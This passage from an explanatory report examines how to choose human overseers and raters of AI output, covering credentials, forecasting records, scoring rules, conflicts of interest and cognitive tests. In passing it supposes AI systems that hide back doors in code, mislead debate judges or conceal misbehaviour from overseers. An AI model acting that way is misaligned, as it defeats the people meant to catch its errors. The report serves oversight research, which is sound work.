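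These weak correlations probably make credentials look less useful than they are. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine a tournament that accepts only people with an IQ above 140. IQ would then seem to have little to do with accuracy, because the entrants hardly differ in it. This problem, called restricted range, can also affect credentials. Suppose that knowledge of a subject has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy among all adults, and that a developer interviews only people with doctorates in it, whose knowledge varies a quarter as much. By the standard formula, the correlation among the people interviewed would be only about 0.14, even though knowledge matters just as much. Short tests also weaken correlations, because luck affects a score based on 30 questions more than one based on 100.

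However, the figure that applies to a developer choosing among people with doctorates is 0.14. Requiring a relevant degree may keep out people who know nothing about the subject, but preferring the candidate with the most impressive degree would help very little.

It is also unclear how far forecasting resembles judging an AI system's work. Most of the data come from questions about geopolitics and economics, where a careful amateur can read the same newspapers as a professor. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that evidence from other fields is thin and that subject expertise might matter more there.

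### When experience produces skill

Klein had studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback.

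Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, using cues they couldn't at first describe. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick shares have a harder time meeting the conditions, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict how well it will do.

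Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his hunches came true. Someone who rates AI output could be misled in a similar way if training removes the mistakes they catch and they take the cleaner output as proof of their good judgement.

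Professionals are rarely skilled at everything they do, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less well with indications of fraud. A software engineer with twenty years' experience has had constant feedback on whether code runs, but perhaps none on whether an AI agent has hidden a back door in it. Employers can't tell from a job title which kinds of judgement a candidate has had feedback on, but they could ask which past mistakes the candidate found out about, and how soon.

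Reputation among colleagues may provide some of this information. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers, who might say that a fire would have spread less if a particular captain had been there. Kahneman and Klein accept this method when the peers agree and there is evidence that their opinion reflects real success. Firefighters can see how much of a building burned down, but colleagues of someone who assesses whether AI systems are scheming may have no comparable result, and their opinion could then rest on how persuasive the person is.

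An interviewer's own impression deserves even less weight. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in them. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed personnel selection among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

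Credentials are poor at ranking qualified people, but some tasks are almost impossible without the right training. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues had specialists write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same fields got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields spent more than half an hour per question on average, with full access to the web, but got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

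Here, intelligence and effort did very little to make up for missing training, which suggests that good judges may not move easily between subjects. But the non-specialists had to find the answers alone, and a debate might have shown them where to look. The specialists' scores may also be slightly too low or too high, because some of the official answers could be wrong.

### Recruiting and checking expert raters

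AI developers now hire specialists to judge work in their own fields. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and an average of 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Experts then compared work by people and AI models without knowing which was which. On OpenAI's measure, experts grading the same work agreed about 71% of the time.

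If every comparison had one right answer and the experts' errors were independent, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). If they tended to make the same errors, they could agree just as often but be right less often. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, such as how much detail a client would want, and stricter screening wouldn't remove it. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

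Developers also need to know that the person who passed the checks is the one doing the judging. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) describes a study in which workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform summarised the abstracts of medical papers. An estimated 33% to 46% of them used a language model to do it. The study was small, the workers were not vetted experts, and writing a summary takes more effort than picking the better of two answers. But anyone who earns a fixed amount per task has a similar incentive to save time.

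A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice is submitting an AI verdict as a human one. If the chatbot is closely related to the model under test, it may miss the same errors. Several raters who do this are like Goldman's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence. Their agreement rate would probably go up, so a developer who watched only that number might think the raters were improving.

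False credentials are easier to deal with, in principle, because a developer can confirm a degree with the university and a medical licence with the regulator. These checks won't catch a qualified person who passes them and then lets somebody else use the account. Developers could have raters do part of their work under supervision and compare it with the rest. A large drop or sudden improvement in the quality of the unsupervised work would be a reason to investigate.

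### Conflicts of interest

A judge who knows the right answer may still have reasons not to give it. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the second, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the second more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This difference doesn't prove that anyone lied, because companies may have mostly sponsored research on drugs they expected to do well, and researchers may sincerely have read unclear results in their sponsor's favour.

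Financial interests are among the easier things for a novice to check. Whoever appoints the judges can ask whether a candidate owns shares in the developer, hopes to work there or depends on it for other contracts. The answers are less useful when every candidate has such ties, which could easily happen if the people who know most about advanced AI systems are those who build them.

A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for an outsider to notice. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. In AI safety, people could exaggerate in both directions, since some people's income depends on systems reaching the market and others' on those systems looking dangerous. Hiring from several fields might help, but only if the people hired from each know enough to do the job.

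The way developers pay judges can create a conflict of interest too. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that an answer is wrong, but expects most other raters to pass it. A flat fee gives the rater no financial reason to hide this opinion, but if there is a bonus for agreeing with the majority, the rater will probably earn more by passing the answer. The developer then loses the dissenting verdicts, which are the only ones that could reveal an error most raters share. A bonus for matching correct answers avoids the problem, but only on questions whose answers the developer already knows.

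Judges who want more work also have a reason to please whoever decides on their next contract. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom the defence regularly hires in a certain type of lawsuit. The witness has an economic interest in giving strong testimony at every trial, because their reputation as a defence witness depends on it. Someone who rates a company's AI models is in much the same position if the managers who want to release the models also decide whether to renew the rater's contract. Letting a separate department or an outside body hire the judges would weaken this pressure, but would probably not remove it while the company still provided the money.

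### Legal requirements for overseers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, for example to screen job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

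Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had moved the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The articles also concern systems in use, so they don't cover people who rate an AI model's answers during training.

Article 26 addresses part of the honesty problem by requiring authority as well as competence, since an overseer who can't stop a system may see little point in objecting to it. But the article doesn't define competence or prescribe a test for it. Until regulators or courts settle what competence is "necessary", an organisation might argue that a relevant degree and a short training course are enough.

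## Selecting by forecasting track record

Forecasting tournaments produce the kind of track record that Goldman's novice often can't get. Organisers ask thousands of people the same questions, wait to see what happens, and score everyone by the same rule. Someone who knows nothing about Italian politics can then see who predicted it well.

### How the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters

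In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The top 2% therefore came from a keen and well-educated group.

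One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. There were 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second, and they stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters gave a probability and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. The project used the doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecast of 90% scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. The researchers averaged each person's scores over days and then over questions.

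Forecasters who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year, however accurate they were. The reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard. After the first year, the researchers selected the top five forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups, regardless of job title or reputation, and these 60 people became the first superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that any organiser with the resources do much the same by recruiting thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

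### Adjusting for difficulty and timing

Forecasters in these tournaments choose which questions to answer, so their raw scores aren't comparable. It is usually much easier to predict whether a secure government will still be in power next month than whether a shaky one will.

The simplest correction is to standardise the scores. For each question, the organiser subtracts the average score of the other people who answered from the forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). The forecaster's overall score is the average of these standardised scores. For example, Hana scores 0.04 on an easy question, where the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Omar scores 0.20 on a hard one, where the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Hana's standardised score is −0.5 and Omar's is −1. Lower scores are better, so Omar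 did better relative to his peers, even though his raw score is five times as high.

Standardising still treats every question as equally informative. Item response models, which come from educational testing, allow for the fact that some questions separate good forecasters from bad ones better than others do. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, simulate forecasters with a model of this kind, in which the average probability that a person gives to the correct answer is:

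1 / (1 + e^(−λ(θ − δ + τ)))

Here θ is the person's skill, δ is the question's difficulty, λ is how sharply the question separates people by skill, and τ is how much easier the question has become since it opened. To score real forecasters, a computer looks for the values of skill and difficulty that best fit all the forecasts. A good forecast raises the estimate of someone's skill more when the question has a high λ.

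The extra complexity of item response models may not help. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament, item response scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions slightly less well than simpler scores did. The correlations were 0.30 for item response scores and 0.36 for simpler scores in one season, and 0.53 and 0.54 in the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein think item response models are most useful when most people answer most of the questions, and that standardised scores may be more practical in open tournaments, where people skip many questions.

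Timing matters too, because forecasting usually gets easier as an event approaches. In the project's second year, untrained people who worked alone had an average (doubled) Brier score of 0.46 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 for forecasts made in its last week. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week. An ordinary forecaster who always waited until the last week would therefore have looked about as good as a superforecaster who answered in the first.

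Schuler and colleagues explain that the plain Brier score rewards waiting because it covers only the days on which a person has a forecast in place. The project's researchers dealt with this in some analyses by giving latecomers their peers' typical score for the days they had missed. But the peers' forecasts also improve over time, so waiting can still pay. Two other options are to treat every missing day as a 50% forecast, or to do this and also count errors more heavily as the end approaches. The table below compares these methods for a question that is open for 100 days, on an event that then happens. (The scores use the undoubled scale.)

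| Forecaster | Plain Brier score | Missing days count as 50% | Later errors also count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% on days 1–50 and 90% on days 51–100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Says nothing until day 91, then 90% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Schuler and colleagues applied such rules to forecasts by 9,694 people on 498 of the project's questions. The superforecasters' lead was larger under the time-weighted rule than under the plain Brier score. But probability training and ordinary teamwork showed benefits only under the plain score, which casts some doubt on the project's well-known finding that brief training makes people better forecasters.

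Their preferred rule gives later errors more weight. They argue that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. But in their simulations, the rule's advantage disappeared when they dropped the assumption that skilled forecasters also tend to answer early and update often. The rule could therefore underrate a skilled person who joins late because of other work.

Developers choosing judges can avoid much of this trouble by having every candidate answer the same questions on the same day. They would learn nothing about how well candidates revise their forecasts over several months, but a judge who gives a single verdict on each AI output doesn't need that skill.

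### How stable the skill is

Atanasov and Himmelstein report several correlations that test whether forecasting scores are mostly luck. If they were, people who did well on one set of questions would do no better than others on the next.

| What was compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, two random halves of each person's questions | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, rankings in seasons 2 and 3 | 0.37 |
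| Good Judgment Project, rankings in seasons 3 and 4 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, volunteers | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, two sets of questions, paid online workers | 0.54 |

The figure of 0.75, which is high for so short a test, comes from 515 people who averaged about 21 questions in each half. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the full set of about 43 questions would have a reliability of about 0.86. However, the random halves cover the same period, so someone who had plenty of free time that year, or followed a particularly good news source, would have had the same advantage on both.

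People's circumstances and motivation can change between seasons. Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. The season figures aren't exactly comparable with the 0.75, because they are correlations between leaderboard rankings, while the 0.75 comes from standardised scores of people who had been fairly active. Still, asking more questions in one season can reduce the effect of luck but can't show whether someone will be as good a year later.

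The two figures for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition compare sets of questions within a season, so the passage of time explains less of the gap between them and 0.75. Luck may have played a larger part there, since volunteers needed only five forecasts to be included. Traders' earnings rankings in prediction markets, where people trade on events, were less consistent from season to season. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between successive seasons was only 0.25 and then 0.18, so an employer would learn less from a candidate's trading profits than from their Brier scores.

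### What to expect from the top 2%

Anyone who selects the top scorers selects partly for luck. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected average next time is that figure multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Correlation | Expected average next time | Share who make the top 2% again |
|---|---|---|
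| 0.75 | 1.8 standard deviations above the mean | About 36% |
| 0.40 | 1.0 standard deviation above the mean | About 12% |

This is regression to the mean. With a correlation of 0.40, close to the correlations between seasons, the chosen group would on average still do better than about five in six forecasters, but most of its members would not qualify a second time.

Mellers and colleagues, who worked on the project, found no evidence that superforecasters regressed toward the mean in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they avoided regression two years in a row. Does this mean their scores contained almost no luck?

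The superforecasters' later scores probably don't reflect their individual skill alone, because the researchers also changed how they worked. They put all 60 into five elite teams of 12, whose members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning. Ordinary forecasters also did better in teams. In the second year, untrained people assigned to regular teams had average scores of 0.38 in a question's first week and 0.16 in its last, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for those working alone (lower is better). Joining a team of excellent forecasters could have helped even more, so someone whose first-year score somewhat overstated their skill could have matched that score with their colleagues' help.

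The superforecasters certainly had some lasting skill. Their scores averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, well ahead of the regular teams. But no equally successful forecasters were kept working alone for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from selecting these people and how much from putting them together. The 2015 paper describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

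An AI developer that hires ten people with excellent records and has each judge alone may therefore benefit less than the superforecasters' results suggest. It would be safer to expect the new judges to do worse than their records, and to test them on fresh questions before relying on them.

### How a record can mislead

A worse forecaster can easily beat a better one over a few dozen questions. Imagine that 100 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time, and another says 60%. The second gets the better score if fewer than 65 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 12%. With only 20 events, the probability is about 23%. In a tournament with thousands of entrants, some weaker forecasters will probably be lucky enough to finish near the top.

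*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the outcomes used for scoring. A forecaster who gives an event a 6% chance when its real chance is 5% has made an excellent forecast, but will get a terrible score if the event happens. The paper proposes scoring people against a better estimate of the real chance. To score a forecaster on one question, the method finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the rest of the questions. It averages their forecasts on that question and measures how far the forecaster being scored was from the average. Averaging roughly the top 5% worked best in the paper's data.

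They tested the method on a 2023 contest run by the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, using 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, gave everyone both a new score and an ordinary score on them, and checked which better predicted accuracy on ten other questions. The new scores predicted better, both in this contest and on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. A developer could therefore learn more about candidates from the same number of questions.

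The method may be risky for choosing overseers, though, because it can penalise someone for being right when the best forecasters are wrong. If the top forecasters give an event a 10% chance, Omar gives it 80%, and it happens, his ordinary Brier score is 0.04. Under the new method it is 0.49, almost as bad as his ordinary score would have been if the event hadn't happened. Omar may just have been lucky, and over many questions the method seems to be right more often than not when it treats such successes as luck. But people who notice what other good judges miss are valuable in oversight, and this method would make them harder to find.

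Competitions can also encourage people to report forecasts they don't believe. A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should state their honest probabilities, but one who wants to win may do better by exaggerating. Consider a contest with 100 entrants and five unrelated events, each with an 80% chance of happening. If everyone says 80%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random tie-break. If one entrant instead says 100% for all five, that person wins outright whenever all the events happen, which is about 33% of the time. Yet the exaggerated forecasts are worse on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.16.

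Choosing the top 2% creates a weaker form of the same incentive, because someone who expects to finish just below the cut-off has little to lose by exaggerating their forecasts. Some researchers have designed contests that encourage honest forecasts by choosing the winner partly at random, but Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used these designs. Paying people according to their own scores, whatever their rank, would remove the financial incentive to exaggerate, but they would still have a reason to do so if a good job depended on the ranking.

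A record also depends on which questions the person chose to answer. Standardising corrects for questions that are hard for everyone, but not for a forecaster who sticks to topics they know unusually well. Among the 515 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, those who attempted more questions tended to be less accurate (the number of questions attempted had a correlation of 0.25 with error). They may have been less selective or spent less time on each question. A judge who has to check whatever an AI system produces can't choose the topics, so a record built on a few familiar ones may overstate how well they would do.

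### From predicting events to judging AI outputs

Even an accurate record of forecasting skill would help developers only if the skill carried over to their own work. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts provides some evidence on this. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation between the experts' performance inside and outside their specialties was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. If both calibration scores are normally distributed, then in about 63% of random pairs of experts, the one who is better calibrated inside their specialty would also be better calibrated outside it.

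So some of the skill seems to be general. A correlation of 0.39 is about as high as the correlations between seasons of the Good Judgment Project, where the subject matter stayed broadly the same, although the people and the measures differed. Tetlock's experts were also somewhat consistent between short-term and long-term forecasts, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. But all these comparisons are between forecasts of events, and forecasting an event is a different task from checking a proof or a piece of code.

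Base rates help forecasters more than they help people reviewing an AI's work. A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases, and the project's training taught forecasters to start from it. If a government has survived 19 of its last 20 confidence votes, a sensible first guess is that it has a 95% chance of surviving the next one. But suppose a reviewer knows that 5% of an AI agent's programs contain a serious fault. Giving each program a 5% chance of being faulty helps no more than Ana did when she gave every claim about Bali a 50% chance. The reviewer has to read and understand the code to find the faulty programs.

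Good forecasters are skilled at discrimination as well as calibration. In the Good Judgment Project, discrimination was more closely related to overall accuracy than calibration was, and Atanasov and Himmelstein write that the best forecasters stood out mainly for their discrimination. But they were discriminating between political events, with the help of newspapers and search engines. A superforecaster with no training in programming would probably struggle with code, just as the non-specialists in the GPQA experiment struggled with science questions.

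Forecasters also have much more time than raters. Good forecasters differ from bad ones partly in how much effort they put into updating their forecasts. Scores on people's last forecasts were more consistent across questions (a correlation of 0.83) than scores on their first ones (0.68), perhaps because some people reliably keep up with the news and others don't. A rater with ten minutes to choose between two answers can't show this persistence, but it might matter more for someone who spends several months assessing whether a new AI system is safe.

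Judges in a debate also face debaters who may try to mislead them. Governments sometimes mislead people about their plans, but elections and other world events aren't designed to fool a particular forecaster. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a person can resist an AI debater trained to win.

The incentives differ as well. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that most of their evidence comes from tournaments that rewarded accuracy and checked it against outcomes. The patterns may be different when people aren't rewarded for accuracy, or are held accountable for their process instead.

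A forecasting record should be most informative when the verdict is itself a prediction, such as whether a reported result will hold up when someone repeats the experiment, or whether a proposed research project will meet its goal. It should be less informative about whether someone can find the false step in an argument. Forecasting skill may still transfer more widely, because accurate forecasters also tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems. To find out, a developer could give the same AI outputs or research proposals to forecasters with strong and weak records who know equally much about the subject, and compare their verdicts with the correct answers, but none of the correlations above comes from such a test.

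Developers could also make the forecasting questions more like the job. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe how a company might run a forecasting tournament for its employees, partly to discover analytical talent, with questions on matters such as launch dates or the progress of clinical trials. An AI company could ask which of two training methods will produce the model that scores better on a test it hasn't run yet, or how many of last month's bug reports will turn out to describe real bugs. These questions resolve within weeks, and answering them well requires some of the knowledge a judge needs. They would be less useful for choosing people to assess risks that may take decades to appear. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect accuracy scores to add little in a tournament on existential risk, where some questions could take a hundred years to resolve.

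### The value of a human record when AI can forecast

An entrant in an online tournament can now submit a good chatbot's forecasts, so a good record may not reflect the entrant's own skill. Records from the original Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015, don't have this problem because no such chatbots existed then. But those records are more than a decade old, and with correlations of about 0.4 from one season to the next, rankings that old are weak evidence of skill today.

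Supervising part of the test would show how well candidates forecast without AI help. But if judges will use AI on the job, a developer also needs to know how much each candidate adds to what the AI can do alone, and the best unaided forecaster may not add the most.

A contribution score, as described by Atanasov and Himmelstein, is the difference between a group's accuracy with a given person and its accuracy without them. Its inventors designed it for crowds, but it also suits this purpose. If 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters always give the same answer and the other has a different source of information, all 20 would have the same ordinary Brier score. But removing one of the 19 would change the group's average very little, while removing the twentieth could make it much less accurate.

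The other 19 could just as well be copies of an AI system. Suppose the system gives each of five events a 90% chance, and four of them happen. Hana submits the system's forecasts as her own. Omar gives a 50% chance to each of the four events that happen and 10% to the fifth.

| | Own Brier score | Score when averaged with the AI system's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hana | 0.17 | 0.17 |
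| Omar | 0.20 | 0.12 |

An ordinary ranking would put Hana ahead of Omar, but her forecasts add nothing to the AI system's. Omar's make the combined forecast considerably more accurate, because he had doubts about the one event that the system got badly wrong. Five questions are far too few to rule out luck. The better the system is, the more questions a developer needs, because most of the evidence about who can correct its errors comes from the questions it gets wrong. If it is badly wrong on 5% of questions, a test with 100 questions will include only about five of these.

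AI entrants would also affect scoring methods that compare people with the best forecasters. If AI systems made up most of the top 5% in a contest, the method proposed in *WOMAC* would largely measure how closely people agreed with AI. The scores might still predict people's accuracy well on ordinary questions, but someone who recognised an error that the leading systems shared would score poorly.

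If an AI system forecasts better than every human candidate, a developer has little reason to let people overrule it on ordinary questions about elections or commodity prices. The case for human judges is stronger when the question is about the system itself, such as whether it would misbehave after release. A system that was hiding something might still forecast everything else accurately, so its public record would be weak evidence of its honesty on that question. A person's record isn't conclusive either, but it is at least separate evidence if they earned it without the system's help.

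## Testing candidates before any outcome is known

A forecasting tournament takes months, and a developer may need judges sooner. Some tests produce a score before any outcome is known. They measure how well candidates reason, whether their answers contradict one another, how they explain themselves, or how closely they agree with other people. Researchers have compared many of these scores with forecasting accuracy, which makes them easier to trust than an interview. But the people in those studies were mostly predicting events, so the correlations are only a rough guide to who would judge AI outputs well.

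### Reasoning tests and questionnaires

The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a passport and its cover cost £110 together, and the passport costs £100 more than the cover. Many people answer that the cover costs £10, but it costs £5. Numeracy tests contain questions about probabilities and percentages, and in matrix tests people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The score on each test is usually the number of correct answers. Thinking-style questionnaires have no correct answers. People rate themselves, for instance on their willingness to consider evidence against their own opinions, which psychologists call actively open-minded thinking.

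The table shows correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected, mostly from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. As before, a negative number means that people with higher scores tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | What the candidate does | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Number series | Fills in the missing number in a sequence | −0.15 to −0.34 |
| Cognitive reflection | Solves problems with a tempting wrong answer | −0.14 to −0.28 |
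| Numeracy | Answers questions on probability and percentages | −0.09 to −0.28 |
| Matrix reasoning | Picks the shape that completes a pattern | −0.15 to −0.23 |
| Political knowledge | Answers factual questions about politics | −0.10 to −0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Rates their own openness to opposing evidence | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Need for closure | Rates their own wish for a firm answer | −0.03 |

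Tests with right answers generally predict accuracy better than self-ratings do. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise found that intelligence was a consistent predictor among the traits they measured before forecasting began. In the Good Judgment Project, combined scores on several reasoning tests had a correlation of −0.27 with forecasting error. The two free tests alone gave −0.28, so the paid tests added nothing. At this correlation, the higher scorer in a random pair would be the better forecaster about 59% of the time.

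Candidates can also guess that an employer wants someone open-minded and rate themselves accordingly. Even honest self-ratings can mislead. Conscientiousness predicts good performance in most occupations, but people in the project who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate (a correlation of 0.13 with error).

### Longer batteries and adaptive testing

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger relationship. The researchers gave 170 people recruited on Facebook about 103 minutes of cognitive tests and asked them to forecast 15 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. The correlation between combined test score and forecasting error was −0.71. In a second sample of 1,194 people, who forecast 36 quantities, it was −0.67. It stayed about the same when the researchers scored the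 second sample using only what they had learned about the tests from the first. The tests therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation in accuracy among new people (0.67² ≈ 0.45).

Several things could explain the gap between this result and the −0.28 above. The battery produced 20 scores for each person instead of two. The forecasting questions were themselves numerical, and people had to answer with several points on a probability distribution, so anyone who struggled with numbers would have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts. The participants probably also varied more in ability than the well-educated volunteers of the Good Judgment Project. As with credentials, the correlation would be weaker among people with doctorates because their scores vary less. A correlation of 0.67 among people in general would fall to about 0.41 among candidates whose test scores vary half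 as much.

Adaptive testing shortens the battery by using each result to choose the next test. It uses an item response model like those for scoring forecasters, with cognitive tests in place of forecasting questions. Researchers first use a large sample to estimate how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones (α). They can then calculate how informative a test would be for a particular candidate. For a single right-or-wrong question, the information is α²P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25α² for a candidate with an even chance, but only about 0.05α² for one with a 95% chance, because that result is easy to predict.

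The computer starts everyone on the test that is most informative for an average person, estimates the person's proficiency from the score, and then picks the remaining test that is most informative at that level. It can also account for how long each test takes. A cognitive reflection test should come before matrix puzzles, for example, because it takes two or three minutes and the puzzles, though very informative, take about 11.

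Merkle and colleagues tried the procedure on 146 people's existing results. The most informative tests measured denominator neglect, the mistake of preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. Scores on these tests alone had a correlation with forecasting error stronger than −0.5, and the correlation levelled off after about an hour of testing. The computer chose much the same order of tests for most people, so tailoring the order to each person may matter less than which tests are used. A fixed set of short tests that takes about 17 minutes reached a correlation of −0.61.

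The tests revealed more about weak candidates than about strong ones. An employer could use the 17-minute set to exclude people who reason poorly, but shouldn't rely on it to rank the finalists. Candidates would also need to take it under supervision, because a chatbot can solve many of these puzzles.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The cognitive tests come from a larger project that produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. According to its abstract, this one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy about a wide variety of events. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.75 correlation between people's accuracy on two halves of their questions in the Good Judgment Project. It would be surprising if an hour's test predicted people's scores better than their own earlier forecasts do. The 75% may instead refer to underlying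 skill, with the effect of luck removed, but the abstract doesn't specify this or whether the figure held in a new sample. Merkle and colleagues' 45% did hold in a new sample, but it covers only the cognitive tests.

The full test also includes real forecasting questions, which nobody can score until the events have happened. A candidate therefore spends an hour on the test, but the employer waits longer for the complete result. The results of the cognitive part are available immediately and are useful on their own, since sensitivity to base rates and skill in updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

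The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate at forecasting as previously identified superforecasters. That share seems high, given that superforecasters were originally the top 2%. Some superforecasters may have become less accurate since they were selected, or a short test may leave little room for the teamwork and frequent updating that helped them in the tournament.

Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are of superforecaster standard. Keeping the top-scoring quarter would retain about 13 of the 20, along with about 237 others. This makes the search much easier, but the employer loses about seven of the best candidates and still has to assess 250 people in some other way.

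### Contradictions and repeated cases

Candidates can reveal poor judgement by contradicting themselves. Suppose a candidate gives a 70% chance that a passport will arrive in time and, a few pages later, a 50% chance that it won't. These can't both be right, because they must add up to 100%. One measure of incoherence is the distance from the candidate's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Here those are 60% and 40%, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

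Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on an 18-item coherence test correlated at −0.50 with forecasting error, and scores on a nine-item version at −0.39. Both correlations are stronger than that of any single reasoning test in the table above. But coherence is only a minimum requirement. Someone who gives the passport a 95% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of not arriving is coherent, but the forecast is still poor if the passport office is on strike.

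Another test includes questions that have no correct answer and records how often people skip them. The skip rate had a correlation of −0.46 with forecasting error, and it seems especially relevant to overseers, who need to recognise when they can't judge an output. But Merkle and colleagues found that their version of the test added little information about overall cognitive proficiency. They modelled proficiency as a single quantity, so they could have missed a separate skill of knowing when not to answer.

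The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index measures consistency in a different way. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, as long as each candidate rates the same set of cases at least twice. The index divides discrimination, which is how much a candidate's ratings differ between cases, by inconsistency, which is how much they differ when the candidate rates the same case again. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three AI-written reports twice, on a scale from 0 to 10.

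| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, then 5 | 6, then 4 | 5, then 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 10, then 8 | 6, then 4 | 2, then 0 | 16 |

Ben and Ana both change each rating by two points between repetitions, but Ben's average ratings are 9, 5 and 1, while Ana's are 6, 5 and 4. The index measures discrimination by multiplying the variance of these averages by the number of repetitions, which gives 2 × 16 = 32 for Ben and 2 × 1 = 2 for Ana. It then divides by the variance between repeated ratings, which is 2 for both, so Ben scores 16 and Ana scores 1. A candidate who wrote down random numbers would also score about 1 on average.

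A high index doesn't prove that the ratings are related to quality. Someone who rated every report by its length would distinguish sharply between reports and give each one the same rating every time. Candidates may also remember their first ratings, so the tester should leave some time between repetitions and mix them with new cases. A low index is more conclusive. If a person's ratings of the same report vary as much as their ratings of different reports, they can't be a useful judge of those reports.

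### Written explanations

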